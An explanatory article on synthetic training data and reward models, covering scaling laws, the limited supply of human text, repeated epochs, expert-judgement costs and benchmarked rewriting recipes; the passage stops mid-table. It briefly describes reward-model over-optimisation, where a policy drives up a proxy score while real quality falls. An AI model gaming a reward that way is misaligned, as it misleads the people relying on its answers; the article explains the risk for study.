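# Synthetic data and reward models as substitutes for scarce human training data

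## What are synthetic data and reward models, and what shortage are they meant to relieve?

Synthetic data is material that one AI model writes, in whole or in part, for training another. A reward model scores answers, and developers train it on records of how people, or sometimes other models, judged earlier answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use both because they can add computing power much faster than they can find good human training data.

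Suppose a developer wants a model that answers questions about tax law. Tax experts have written 10,000 answers to real questions. They have also made 5,000 comparisons, each by an expert who read two answers to the same question and marked the better one. The developer would like a hundred times as many of both, but doesn't have the money or enough willing experts to get them.

### How a language model learns

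A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. If the tax answers average 300 words, each is about 400 tokens, and the whole collection is about four million tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. No one has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers.

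The developer then measures how well this has worked by testing the model on text kept out of training. The held-out loss is the average of −ln *p* over that text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss and a probability of one half adds 0.69, so lower is better. A model that narrowed every next token to 31 equally likely candidates would have a loss of about 3.43. Some researchers instead report bits per byte, calculated by summing −log₂ *p* over the text and dividing by its length in bytes, so that they can compare models that split text into tokens differently.

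A pretrained model only continues text. Given a question about deducting the cost of a home office, it may well produce three more tax questions, because web pages often list questions together. The later stages of training, called post-training, shape how the model behaves. The tax developer would first train the model to imitate the 10,000 expert answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model drafts answers, each draft receives a reward, and training makes drafts like the high-reward ones more likely. During this stage, researchers call the model the policy. When the rewards come from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

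### What it means for data to be the limit

Researchers predict what a larger training run will achieve with a scaling law, a formula fitted to many smaller runs. The best-known one dates from 2022 and carries the name of Chinchilla, a model from the AI company DeepMind:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the held-out loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to measured losses, and *E* is the part of the loss that adding parameters or text would never remove. A training run takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations.

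While fresh text is plentiful, a developer with more compute raises *N* and *D* together, and both fractions shrink. The usual rule is about 20 tokens per parameter, which Tramel, a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, works out as 1.4 trillion tokens for a model of 70 billion parameters in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* (2026). *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the compute-limited setting. In the data-limited setting, *D* can no longer grow, so the term *B*/*D*^β stays the same however much compute the developer uses. Extra compute can go into a bigger model, but this cannot reduce the loss for long, because raising *N* shrinks only one of the three terms. It can also go into more epochs, which are complete passes over the same text, but according to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*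 (2026), compute used this way "buys only repeated passes over the same tokens".

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tests how much a language model can improve when training text is limited but computing is not. The researchers fixed a corpus of 200 million tokens of web text. Repeating the corpus lowered the held-out loss of a model with 300 million parameters for a while, and then the loss rose because the model was fitting accidents of the training text that do not recur elsewhere. Enlarging the model helped little. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A penalty on large parameter values about 30 times stronger than usual stopped the loss from rising, but the fitted curve for ever larger single models still levels off at a loss of 3.43. Averaging the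 predictions of several separately trained models brought the loss below that, so the limit depends partly on the training method, although every method they tried had one.

The same pattern appeared on a larger corpus when Roberts, Ahmed and their co-authors trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens. Its loss on text outside the training set got worse after three epochs.

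Researchers study such miniatures because compute is growing much faster than the supply of text. According to the estimates that Kim and colleagues use, web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. If both rates held for five years, compute would grow about a thousandfold and text by 16%. People in the industry speak of a "data wall", though they disagree about how near it is. Tramel compares two well-known remarks on the subject. In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that pretraining in its familiar form would end because "we have but one internet". A year later, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said he saw no walls.

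### Scarce text and scarce judgements

The tax developer is short of two different things, and the difference matters for what can replace them.

Most pretraining text already exists. People wrote it for their own purposes, and a developer can collect it in bulk at a low price per token, but the supply is limited. Pretraining needs so much text that the developer's four million tokens of expert answers would make little difference. They amount to only a fiftieth of the deliberately small corpus in the experiment above. In practice, the developer will start from a model that someone else has pretrained on trillions of tokens, and how well that model handles tax law depends on how much tax law was on the web.

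Developers have to commission judgements from people. These can be grades on a scale, comparisons between two replies, or example answers in which an expert shows what a good reply looks like. An example answer is also a text, but it counts here as a judgement because the developer pays for an expert to show how the model should behave. Money and experts' time limit how many judgements a developer can collect. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, a survey, notes that comparisons look simple but that good ones are expensive and slow to collect in large numbers.

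Each comparison also carries very little information. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the expert verdicts in all 5,000 comparisons would fit into 625 bytes, about the size of a hundred words of plain text. The answers themselves contain far more information, but the experts contribute only the verdicts.

Reusing human judgements helps even less than reusing text, because in reinforcement learning the policy keeps producing new answers, and each one needs a score. The 5,000 comparisons cover at most 10,000 answers, all written before this round of training began, so no expert has seen the new ones.

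### The two substitutes

Synthetic data addresses the shortage by having a model, the generator, write more training data. In the lecture *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, Lambert counts any training data that an AI model generated "in some part", including new questions, new answers and corrections to existing ones. A common form in pretraining is the rewrite, in which the generator puts the content of a human document into another form. In Tramel's one-sentence example about Californian electricity, the wording changes completely, but the state, the year, the 285 terawatt-hours and solar power's one-fifth share stay the same. Roberts and colleagues had their generators turn each web page into a tutorial, a table, a list of frequently asked questions or a mathematical exposition, and they describe rewrites as now standard in pretraining corpora. If the tax developer made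 all four versions of every expert answer, 10,000 documents would become 50,000, including the originals. The generator could also answer questions that no expert has touched. If it is a stronger model than the one being trained, this is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The method is fairly new in post-training. Lambert says it worked only once models of the class of GPT-4, released in 2023, were available, because earlier ones were too unreliable to write or check training data.

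A reward model takes the place of the expert who would otherwise have to read every draft. The tax developer trains it on the 5,000 comparisons until it scores the answer the expert chose higher than the one the expert passed over. If the training succeeds, its scores are also meaningful for answers outside the 5,000 pairs, so the policy can draft a million answers and have them all scored without taking any more of an expert's time. A developer can also have a general-purpose model make the comparisons. Those comparisons are themselves synthetic data, so one system often uses both substitutes. Lambert estimates that a preference judgement costs between $1 and $10 or more from a human and under one cent from a model. At those rates, the half-million comparisons that the tax developer wants would cost at least $500,000 from people, probably several times that for tax experts, and less than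 $5,000 from a model.

Both methods use compute to produce training signal. Roberts and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, while rewriting takes about four per parameter of the generator, two to read the source and two to write the new version. A generator as large as the model being trained therefore adds two thirds to the compute needed for every rewritten token. Smaller generators add much less. In Tramel's example, a 12-billion-parameter generator writes 1.9 trillion tokens with about 15% of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 6.3 trillion tokens, counting only the writing. A reward model also uses compute, since it has to process every draft it scores.

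Neither method creates new expertise in tax law. The generator and the reward model are both imperfect models of a human source, and what they add is limited by that source and by whatever else went into their training. Tramel calls synthetic data "a multiplier on real data, not a replacement for it (yet)". A generator whose training text predates the latest budget may repeat last year's allowance in a thousand fluent answers. A reward model may give high scores to answers that cite many statutes because the answers experts preferred happened to cite many. Lambert cites a rule of thumb from early debates about machine feedback that human judgements are noisy but have little bias, while a model's judgements are consistent but biased. Collecting more expert comparisons will therefore average out occasional misreadings and wrong clicks, but a reward model biased towards statutes will keep that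 bias even over a million more scores.

### KL divergence

To say how far a model has moved from its source, or from where it started, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL divergence for short. It compares two probability distributions, *P* and *Q*:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of *P* from *Q* is the average logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under *P* and its probability under *Q*, where the outputs are drawn from *P*.

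Suppose that before reinforcement learning, the tax model opens its answers about home offices with "Yes" half of the time and "It depends" the other half. After training, it opens with "Yes" 90% of the time. For that one choice, the divergence of the trained policy from the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If nothing had changed, it would be zero. The divergence rises steeply when training makes a rare opening common. If an opening went from 1% to 50%, the divergence would be 1.61. The divergence over a whole answer is the sum of the contributions from each token. Developers often subtract a multiple of this quantity from the reward, so that the policy needs a higher reward to justify moving further from the starting model.

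The order of the two distributions matters. With the starting model as *P* and the trained policy as *Q*, the same example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37. Lambert shows that a model's loss is the sum of the unpredictability of the text itself and the KL divergence of the model from the text. If human experts open with "Yes" half of the time and the model puts 90% on it, the average loss at that point is 1.20. The experts' unpredictability, which no model could remove, accounts for 0.69, and the model's error accounts for the other 0.51. Pretraining on human text is meant to reduce that error. When rewrites are added, the model learns to match a mixture of human and generated text but is tested on something else. Roberts and colleagues therefore give their scaling law a term that depends on the share of rewrites and approximates the KL divergence between the training text and the test text.

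The danger with synthetic data is model collapse, in which successive generations of models trained on model-written text get worse, typically losing rare facts and phrasings first. The danger with reward models is over-optimisation, in which the score that training maximises (the proxy reward) keeps rising while the quality people want (the gold reward) falls.

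## How close is the limit on human text, and how far does repeating it go?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power and data behind AI systems, has twice estimated when training sets will outgrow the supply of public human text. Its estimate of usable text rose from about 10 trillion tokens in 2022 to about 300 trillion in 2024, mostly because it changed what it counted as usable.

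### The two forecasts

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of ML data?*, estimated when training sets would outgrow the available stock of text. They projected the size of training sets in two ways, by extending the historical trend and by using the Chinchilla law to calculate how much text the forecast compute would require. They modelled high-quality text as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Demand overtook the stock of this text in 2024 on both projections, and allowing for uncertainty, they forecast that it would run out before 2026. Low-quality text would last until somewhere between 2030 and 2050. They called their assumptions unrealistic because these allowed for no major gains in data efficiency. Epoch staff, when polled, put the chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training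 compute by 2040 at only about 20%.

Two findings then raised the estimate. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections, which raised the stock of good text about fivefold. They also found that models could train on the same text several times without much loss, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the effective stock at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The team gave an 80% chance that developers would be using all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

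The 300 trillion tokens already include repetition, so a developer who plans four epochs can't multiply that figure by four. Dividing it by the factor of two to five for repetition leaves perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text.

The date also depends on how many tokens developers use per parameter. At the usual 20, the stock is enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028. But a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards, so developers often go far beyond 20. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about ten times the usual ratio. If everyone used five times the usual ratio, the stock would be fully used by 2027, and at a hundred times it would have been by 2025. Slower growth in pretraining makes the date later. According to Transformer's *Where have the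 really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than its predecessor until GPT-5 broke the pattern in 2025.

Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Meta's Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion, among the largest training sets that developers disclosed in 2025. Qwen3's total is 12% of Epoch's central estimate, but between a quarter and three fifths of the distinct text on which that estimate is based. Neither total counts only human text, because Qwen3's includes synthetic data and Llama 4's includes images and video. The companies with the strongest closed models seldom publish a count.

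Epoch's estimates cover only public text written by people. Villalobos and colleagues left out private messages because they expected legal problems and because the messages are spread across competing platforms. They left out images and video because they thought these less likely to become the bottleneck, and synthetic data because in 2024 it had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. They did not expect progress to stop as soon as the text runs out. They calculated that enlarging the model while the training set stays fixed could bring gains equivalent to a hundredfold increase in compute before the gains levelled off.

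### The price of expert judgements

Experts can keep making new judgements, so the supply depends on how much each judgement costs and how many qualified people will do the work.

凤凰网's article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) explains why AI companies now buy more elaborate judgements than simple comparisons. A program can check whether code runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. Companies have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in their field looks like. One worker joined several hundred others on a project run by Mercor, which sells training data. They wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours, and someone else then reviewed it.

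The advertisement that led her to Mercor offered $45 an hour and up. At that rate, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, before review and the company's margin, compared with Lambert's $1 to $10 or more for a single human preference. On the same terms, the tax developer's 10,000 expert answers would cost at least $1.35 million. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting firm's blog post, cites a *Time* investigation as reporting that each major lab spends roughly $1 billion a year. It also lists hourly pay from $15 for entry-level work to more than $500 for specialists. Those figures are rough, but most developers have far less than even a tenth of that budget.

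Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off office staff, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who also work at night, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find jobs. Some of the current supply of workers depends on a poor job market elsewhere and could shrink if that market improved. The work is also unsteady. One Mercor worker's project was paused after two days and then cancelled.

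### The Chinchilla law in numbers

Repeating text requires only compute, not writers or a generator, so it is the baseline that synthetic data must beat. Researchers measure repetition against the Chinchilla law, *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, fitted this law to 60 small models that each went once through part of FineWeb, a filtered collection of web pages. They found *E* = 1.84, *A* = 217, α = 0.30, *B* = 4,964 and β = 0.43. For a model with one billion parameters and one billion training tokens, the three terms come to:

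- 1.84 for *E*, the unpredictability of the text itself;
- 0.43 for *A*/*N*^α, the cost of a model too small to represent every pattern in the text;
- 0.71 for *B*/*D*^β, the cost of having seen too little text.

The predicted loss is 2.98. Doubling the parameters would cut the middle term by 19%, or 0.08, and doubling the text would cut the last term by 26%, or 0.18. A developer with plenty of compute but no more text can get only the smaller reduction, unless training on the same text again provides some of the benefit of new text.

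Muennighoff and colleagues put a value on such passes in 2023. Their formula replaces *D* with an effective amount of data:

$$\hat{D} = U\left(1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)\right)$$

*U* is the number of unique tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *R*\* is a constant fitted to experiments. While *R* is small, a repeated pass counts almost as much as fresh text. Later passes add progressively less, and all the passes together are equivalent to at most *U*(1 + *R*\*) tokens of fresh text.

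A model trained for four epochs on one billion unique tokens repeats them three times, so *R* = 3. Lovelace and colleagues fitted an *R*\* of 7.75 to their own runs, which makes the four billion tokens of training worth 3.49 billion fresh ones. The *R*\* of 23.8 that they obtained from the 2023 runs makes them worth 3.82 billion. In both cases the three repeated passes keep more than four fifths of their value, which is the origin of a common rule that up to four epochs are nearly as good as new text.

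The formula has a flaw that matters at higher counts. In it, an extra pass can be worthless but never harmful, whereas in experiments the held-out loss eventually rises. It also gives a repeated token the same value for a small model as for a large one, unless one adds a further correction for model size. Lovelace and colleagues instead count every repeated token in full and add a separate penalty for overfitting, which means learning accidents of the training text:

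$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P\,R\,\frac{N}{U}$$

With their *P* of 0.023, the two approaches give these losses for a billion-parameter model trained on a billion unique tokens:

| Epochs | If every pass were fresh text | Effective-data formula | Additive penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| 4 | 2.66 | 2.69 | 2.73 |
| 6 | 2.60 | 2.64 | 2.72 |
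| 16 | 2.49 | 2.57 | 2.83 |

Under the additive law, the loss is lowest after about six epochs and then rises. For a model a quarter of the size, the same constants give a minimum at about 16 epochs, because the penalty grows with the number of parameters per unique token. This simple version explains 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants explains 99%. In that version, each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

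A law that fits old runs well may still lead to poor choices for new ones, so the researchers also tested those choices. They fixed 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, used each law to choose the best model size and number of epochs, and trained the resulting models. The Chinchilla law, which treats repeated text as new, led to 700 million parameters, 10 epochs and a perplexity of 20.44. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, so this is the uncertainty of a choice among about 20 equally likely tokens. The 2023 formula led to 950 million parameters, 7 epochs and a perplexity of 19.34. The additive law, in its four-constant version, led to 2.2 billion parameters, 3 epochs and a perplexity of 17.73, which is a loss 0.14 lower than the Chinchilla law's. The order was the same at the two smaller compute budgets they tried. The gain was smaller on question-answering and similar benchmarks,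 from 1.38 to 1.34 bits per byte.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues had given the opposite advice, to train smaller models for more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had borrowed from other researchers' training runs. When Lovelace's team refitted the constants to the runs from Muennighoff's team, the 2023 formula also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

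### What happened to the four-epoch rule

Later experiments show that four epochs is a reasonable figure for some models but not others. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of the same size on repeated text and on fresh text, then estimated how much fresh text would have given the same loss as the repeated text. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, including repeats, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that allow the comparison, the model was worse than if it had stopped after one pass.

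When the corpus was fixed at a billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The best number hardly changed when the amount of unique text grew in proportion to the model. Much of the disagreement among earlier papers about whether large models tolerate repetition badly comes from whether the corpus was kept the same size or scaled with the model.

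Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, conclude that repeated tokens lose value as the number of tokens per parameter rises, whereas Chai and Xiong find that they gain value. Qin and colleagues also find that the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio, but this is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million parameters. They inferred the value of a repeat by inverting a fitted law, and Chai and Xiong show on their own runs that this procedure turns tiny errors in the fit into large errors in the value. The values that Chai and Xiong read directly from measured curves seem more reliable, though their main grid stops at 361 million parameters.

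The order in which a developer repeats text matters too. With the same number of repeats, training on one portion of the corpus several times in a row before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large increase for these experiments. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of repeats also differs substantially between kinds of high-quality text. For the tax developer, a number that works for web pages may be wrong for statutes.

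Developers repeat text at scale. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes two models trained for four passes over 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text, on the grounds that models can learn more from repeated good text than from a larger corpus of lower average quality.

### Getting more from the same text

All of these counts depend on the training method, and most of the experiments used methods tuned for a single pass. The strong penalty on large parameters that Kim and colleagues used is called weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold reduced the overfitting constant *P* by about 70%. The increase makes a model slightly worse in a single pass, so it helps only when there is enough compute for many passes or a very large model. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, it lowered perplexity from 23.13 to 20.34.

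Kim and colleagues express such gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the ordinary method would need to reach the same loss. At 200 million tokens, the ordinary method's best loss was 3.75. Strong weight decay made a single model of 1.4 billion parameters 2.09 times as data-efficient, and they estimated from a fitted curve that ever larger models would approach 2.29 times. Averaging the predictions of five such models raised data efficiency to 3.75 times. Their best-known figure, 5.17 times, is the estimated limit for infinitely many models of infinite size, at a loss of 3.17. Because that estimate rests on one fitted curve extrapolated from another, the ensemble's 3.75 times is a better measure of what anyone has achieved. They found similar ratios up to 1.6 billion tokens, which is still thousands of times less than a frontier training set.

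Averaging helps because separately trained models make partly different mistakes. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, analyse a simplified model in which the error of an ensemble of *K* members is

$$\text{error}(K) = C_{\text{shared}} + \frac{C_{\text{single}} - C_{\text{shared}}}{K}$$

*C*_single is the error of one member, and *C*_shared is the part of it that any two members have in common. Adding members shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't reduce the shared part, which includes mistakes that come from the text all the members were trained on. In their theory, averaging removes the part of the error that grows late in training, so an ensemble can often be trained for longer. In their language-model experiments, an ensemble of four models had a loss 0.16 lower than a single model of twice the width trained with the same compute.

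Running an ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute as running one of its members. Kim and colleagues avoided most of that extra compute by generating text with an ensemble and training a single small model on a mixture of this text and the original corpus. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. This is a form of distillation, so part of the gain reaches the final model through synthetic data.

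Further regularisation, the general name for methods that restrain overfitting, has added less. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplemented ordinary training by hiding random input tokens and still requiring the model to predict the next one. On top of strong weight decay, this had about the same effect as training on 1.3 times as much unique text, and the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The same model's score on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, rose only from 45% to 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper also corrects an earlier impression that diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right, use scarce text better. The diffusion model had a lower loss than the left-to-right model with ordinary weight decay, 3.60 against 3.88, but a slightly higher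 one with strong weight decay, 3.48 against 3.42.

If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and developers keep to a fixed number of tokens per parameter, the text they need doubles each year. A method that is 3.75 times as data-efficient would then postpone the shortage by a little under two years, and one that is 5.17 times as data-efficient would postpone it by about two years and four months. These estimates assume that ratios measured on small corpora hold at trillions of tokens and that developers have the extra compute these methods need.

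Repeating text also takes time. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, found that training on repeated text works better with smaller batches, the sets of passages a model processes before each update to its parameters. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters and a billion unique tokens, cutting the batch from 512 passages to 64 moved the best stopping point from 8 epochs to 20 and lowered the loss from 3.124 to 2.977. Regrouping the documents into new passages at every epoch and changing how the model stores its vocabulary moved the stopping point to 32 epochs and lowered the loss to 2.946. But smaller batches require many more updates, which have to happen one after another, so adding chips speeds up training only to a degree. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens could take more than 20 years to reach the near-optimal stopping point.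 A developer with a deadline would have to use larger batches or stop earlier, and accept a higher loss.

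## How is synthetic training text made, and which recipes work?

Synthetic text can give a model new sentences to train on, whereas a second pass over a web page repeats the old ones. To make this text, some developers give a generator only a topic, while others give it an existing page to rewrite, or a document and a list of things in it to connect.

### Writing from a topic

In the oldest of these recipes, a strong model writes from what it already knows. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li prompted GPT-4 for children's stories containing particular words and trained very small models on the results. Microsoft's phi models, from the same year, were trained partly on synthetic textbooks and coding exercises. To avoid repetitive text, the phi team varied the topic, the intended reader and the function names in the exercises. According to *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale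 Pretraining* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025), phi models with fewer than two billion parameters beat models up to ten times their size. In 2024, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, released Cosmopedia, a collection of more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the open model Mixtral 8x7B.

A prompt such as "write a textbook chapter on home-office deductions" contains almost no tax law, so every rule and figure in the chapter must come from the generator's parameters. A larger generator stores more facts but costs more to run.

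Maini and his co-authors at DatologyAI, which sells data curation, tested how much of the benefit comes from the generator's knowledge. They trained models with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, half of them good web text. When the other half repeated the same web text, the models averaged 45.5% on 14 benchmarks. They averaged 47.1% when the other half was Cosmopedia, and 46.7% when it was plain summaries of the same web pages. The summaries came from a model with 8 billion parameters and a three-sentence prompt, yet they gave three quarters of Cosmopedia's gain. Much of a synthetic textbook's value therefore seems to come from fitting more information into each token, which a generator can also do by rewriting facts from existing text.

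### Rewriting web pages

A rewriting prompt includes the whole page, so the generator only has to understand the facts and restate them. Suppose the tax developer's web collection contains this passage, invented for the purpose:

> Working from home?? You can claim 6 crowns for each full day, max 210 days a year, no receipts needed. Half days don't count. If you've got a separate office room you can claim what it really costs instead, but you'll need to keep the bills!

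As a list of frequently asked questions, it might become:

> *Who can claim the daily rate?* Anyone who works from home for a full day can claim it. Half days do not count.
>
> *How much is it?* It is 6 crowns a day, for up to 210 days a year.
>
> *Do I need receipts?* You don't need receipts for the daily rate. If you claim the actual cost of a separate office room instead, you must keep the bills.

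As a table:

| | Daily rate | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Who can claim | Anyone working a full day at home | Anyone with a separate office room |
| Amount | 6 crowns a day | What the room costs |
| Yearly limit | 210 days | None mentioned |
| Receipts | Not needed | Needed |

And as a maths problem:

> Ana worked from home for 230 full days and 20 half days in one year. How much can she claim at the daily rate? *Solution:* Half days do not count, and the limit is 210 days. Ana can claim 210 × 6 = 1,260 crowns.

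All the tax rules in these versions come from the page. The generator added only Ana, her working days and the multiplication. The original passage just states the limit and the rule about half days, but the model being trained has to apply them to predict the solution token by token.

WRAP, a 2024 method, uses a fairly small model to rephrase web pages as questions and answers or in the style of Wikipedia, and mixes the results with the original pages. Maini and colleagues report that this made pretraining more than three times faster. For its later Nemotron-CC dataset, NVIDIA chose prompts according to the quality of the page. A model paraphrased poor pages in the style of Wikipedia and turned good ones into varied questions, condensed versions, textbook-like passages and lists of facts.

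Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, tried to reuse the pages that developers discard, which can be up to 99% of what they collect. Their method, REWIRE, gives each page to Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, as a rough draft. The model has to identify the draft's purpose, plan how an expert would approach the task, and then write a better version. A classifier keeps the best tenth of the rewrites, about 82% of which came from pages that the usual quality filter would have discarded. Mixing these rewrites with good web text raised the average score on 22 tasks by 1.0 percentage point for a model with one billion parameters and by 2.5 points for one with seven billion.

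This kind of guided rewriting can keep very little of its source. One of the sample pages is spam, with strings of random words around the search phrase "insert excel into onenote". Llama turned it into a tutorial with three ways to put a spreadsheet into a note-taking program. The page supplied only the topic, so the accuracy of the instructions depends on what Llama learned in training, as in Cosmopedia. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the risk of invented facts. Still, adding the rewrites to the training data raised their larger model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 36.1% to 40.6% under one of its two scoring methods.

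Some later methods train the generator for the task instead of only prompting it. *RePro* (2025) trains a rewriter to stay faithful to the original page, and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) keeps updating the generator to suit the model trained on its output.

### Which formats work best

The inventors of these recipes had each tested them against different baselines. In April 2026, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, a team led from Hugging Face, compared the main prompts under the same conditions in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, generating over a trillion tokens. They started from FineWeb pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. For each prompt, a generator, usually the one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of these pages. The team then trained a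 new model, the student, on 21 billion tokens, half rewrites and half original pages. Every student had 1.2 billion parameters, except in experiments on student size.

The score is an average over 12 benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, reasoning, common sense, maths and tables. The main baseline was DCLM, a heavily filtered web corpus that had scored best among eight existing datasets, four of them synthetic.

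| What the student trained on | Score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages + maths problems | 15.31 |
| FineWeb pages + tables | 14.83 |
| FineWeb pages + varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| FineWeb pages + FAQs | 14.45 |
| FineWeb pages + tutorials | 14.30 |
| DCLM web text only | 13.77 |
| FineWeb pages + continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| FineWeb pages + guided rewrites (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
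| FineWeb pages + condensed versions (Nemotron-CC) | 13.17 |
| FineWeb pages + Wikipedia-style paraphrases (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| FineWeb pages + lists of facts (Nemotron-CC) | 13.11 |
| FineWeb pages + summaries | 13.01 |
| The same FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| FineWeb pages + textbook-like passages (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |

When the team repeated some runs with different random seeds, scores typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5, so neighbouring rows may not differ. A clearer pattern is that prompts that break a page into questions, tables or steps beat DCLM, while those that restate it as prose do not, though nearly all of them improve on the FineWeb pages alone.

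Most of the maths format's average lead over DCLM comes from one benchmark. SQuAD v2, a test of finding answers in a passage, accounts for about 0.9 of the 1.5 points, with the score rising from 42.56 to 53.81. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score rose only from 10.87 to 12.36. Niklaus and his co-authors warn that some of the benefit may come from the synthetic formats resembling the benchmarks.

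Their student models also scored lower than those trained on DCLM on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. The choice of web pages probably explains much of this gap, though the team attributes it to the synthetic text. Training on FineWeb pages alone gave a HellaSwag score of 7.51, against 9.25 for DCLM. Adding maths problems to FineWeb raised its score to 7.68, while combining tutorials with DCLM text gave 8.87.

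### How large the generator has to be

With the maths prompt, the score rose from 13.80 to 15.31 when the Gemma 3 generator grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters. Larger generators did no better, with scores of 15.06 at 4 billion, 14.68 at 12 billion and 14.76 at 27 billion. The result was similar for a student with 6.2 billion parameters, which scored 16.85 with the 1-billion generator and 16.69 with the largest.

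Maini and colleagues found a similar plateau at a slightly larger generator size. Students trained on rewrites from Llama models scored 47.3% with a one-billion-parameter generator, 48.8% with three billion and 49.2% with eight billion. The choice of model family made little difference, and a generator's general ability did not predict the quality of its rewrites. Of the four generators they compared, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest benchmark score, 59.6%, but its rewrites produced the best student, at 49.9%. Phi-4 had the highest benchmark score, 66.6%, and its student reached 49.5%. This would be expected if the generator is rearranging facts already in the prompt.

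Nguyen and colleagues had argued that their method needs a larger model because it relies on the generator's knowledge and reasoning, but they did not try a smaller one. Niklaus and colleagues did, using the same guided-rewrite prompt with Gemma 3:

| Generator parameters | Maths prompt | Guided-rewrite prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 13.29 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 13.72 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 14.58 |
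| 12 billion | 14.68 | 14.33 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 14.24 |

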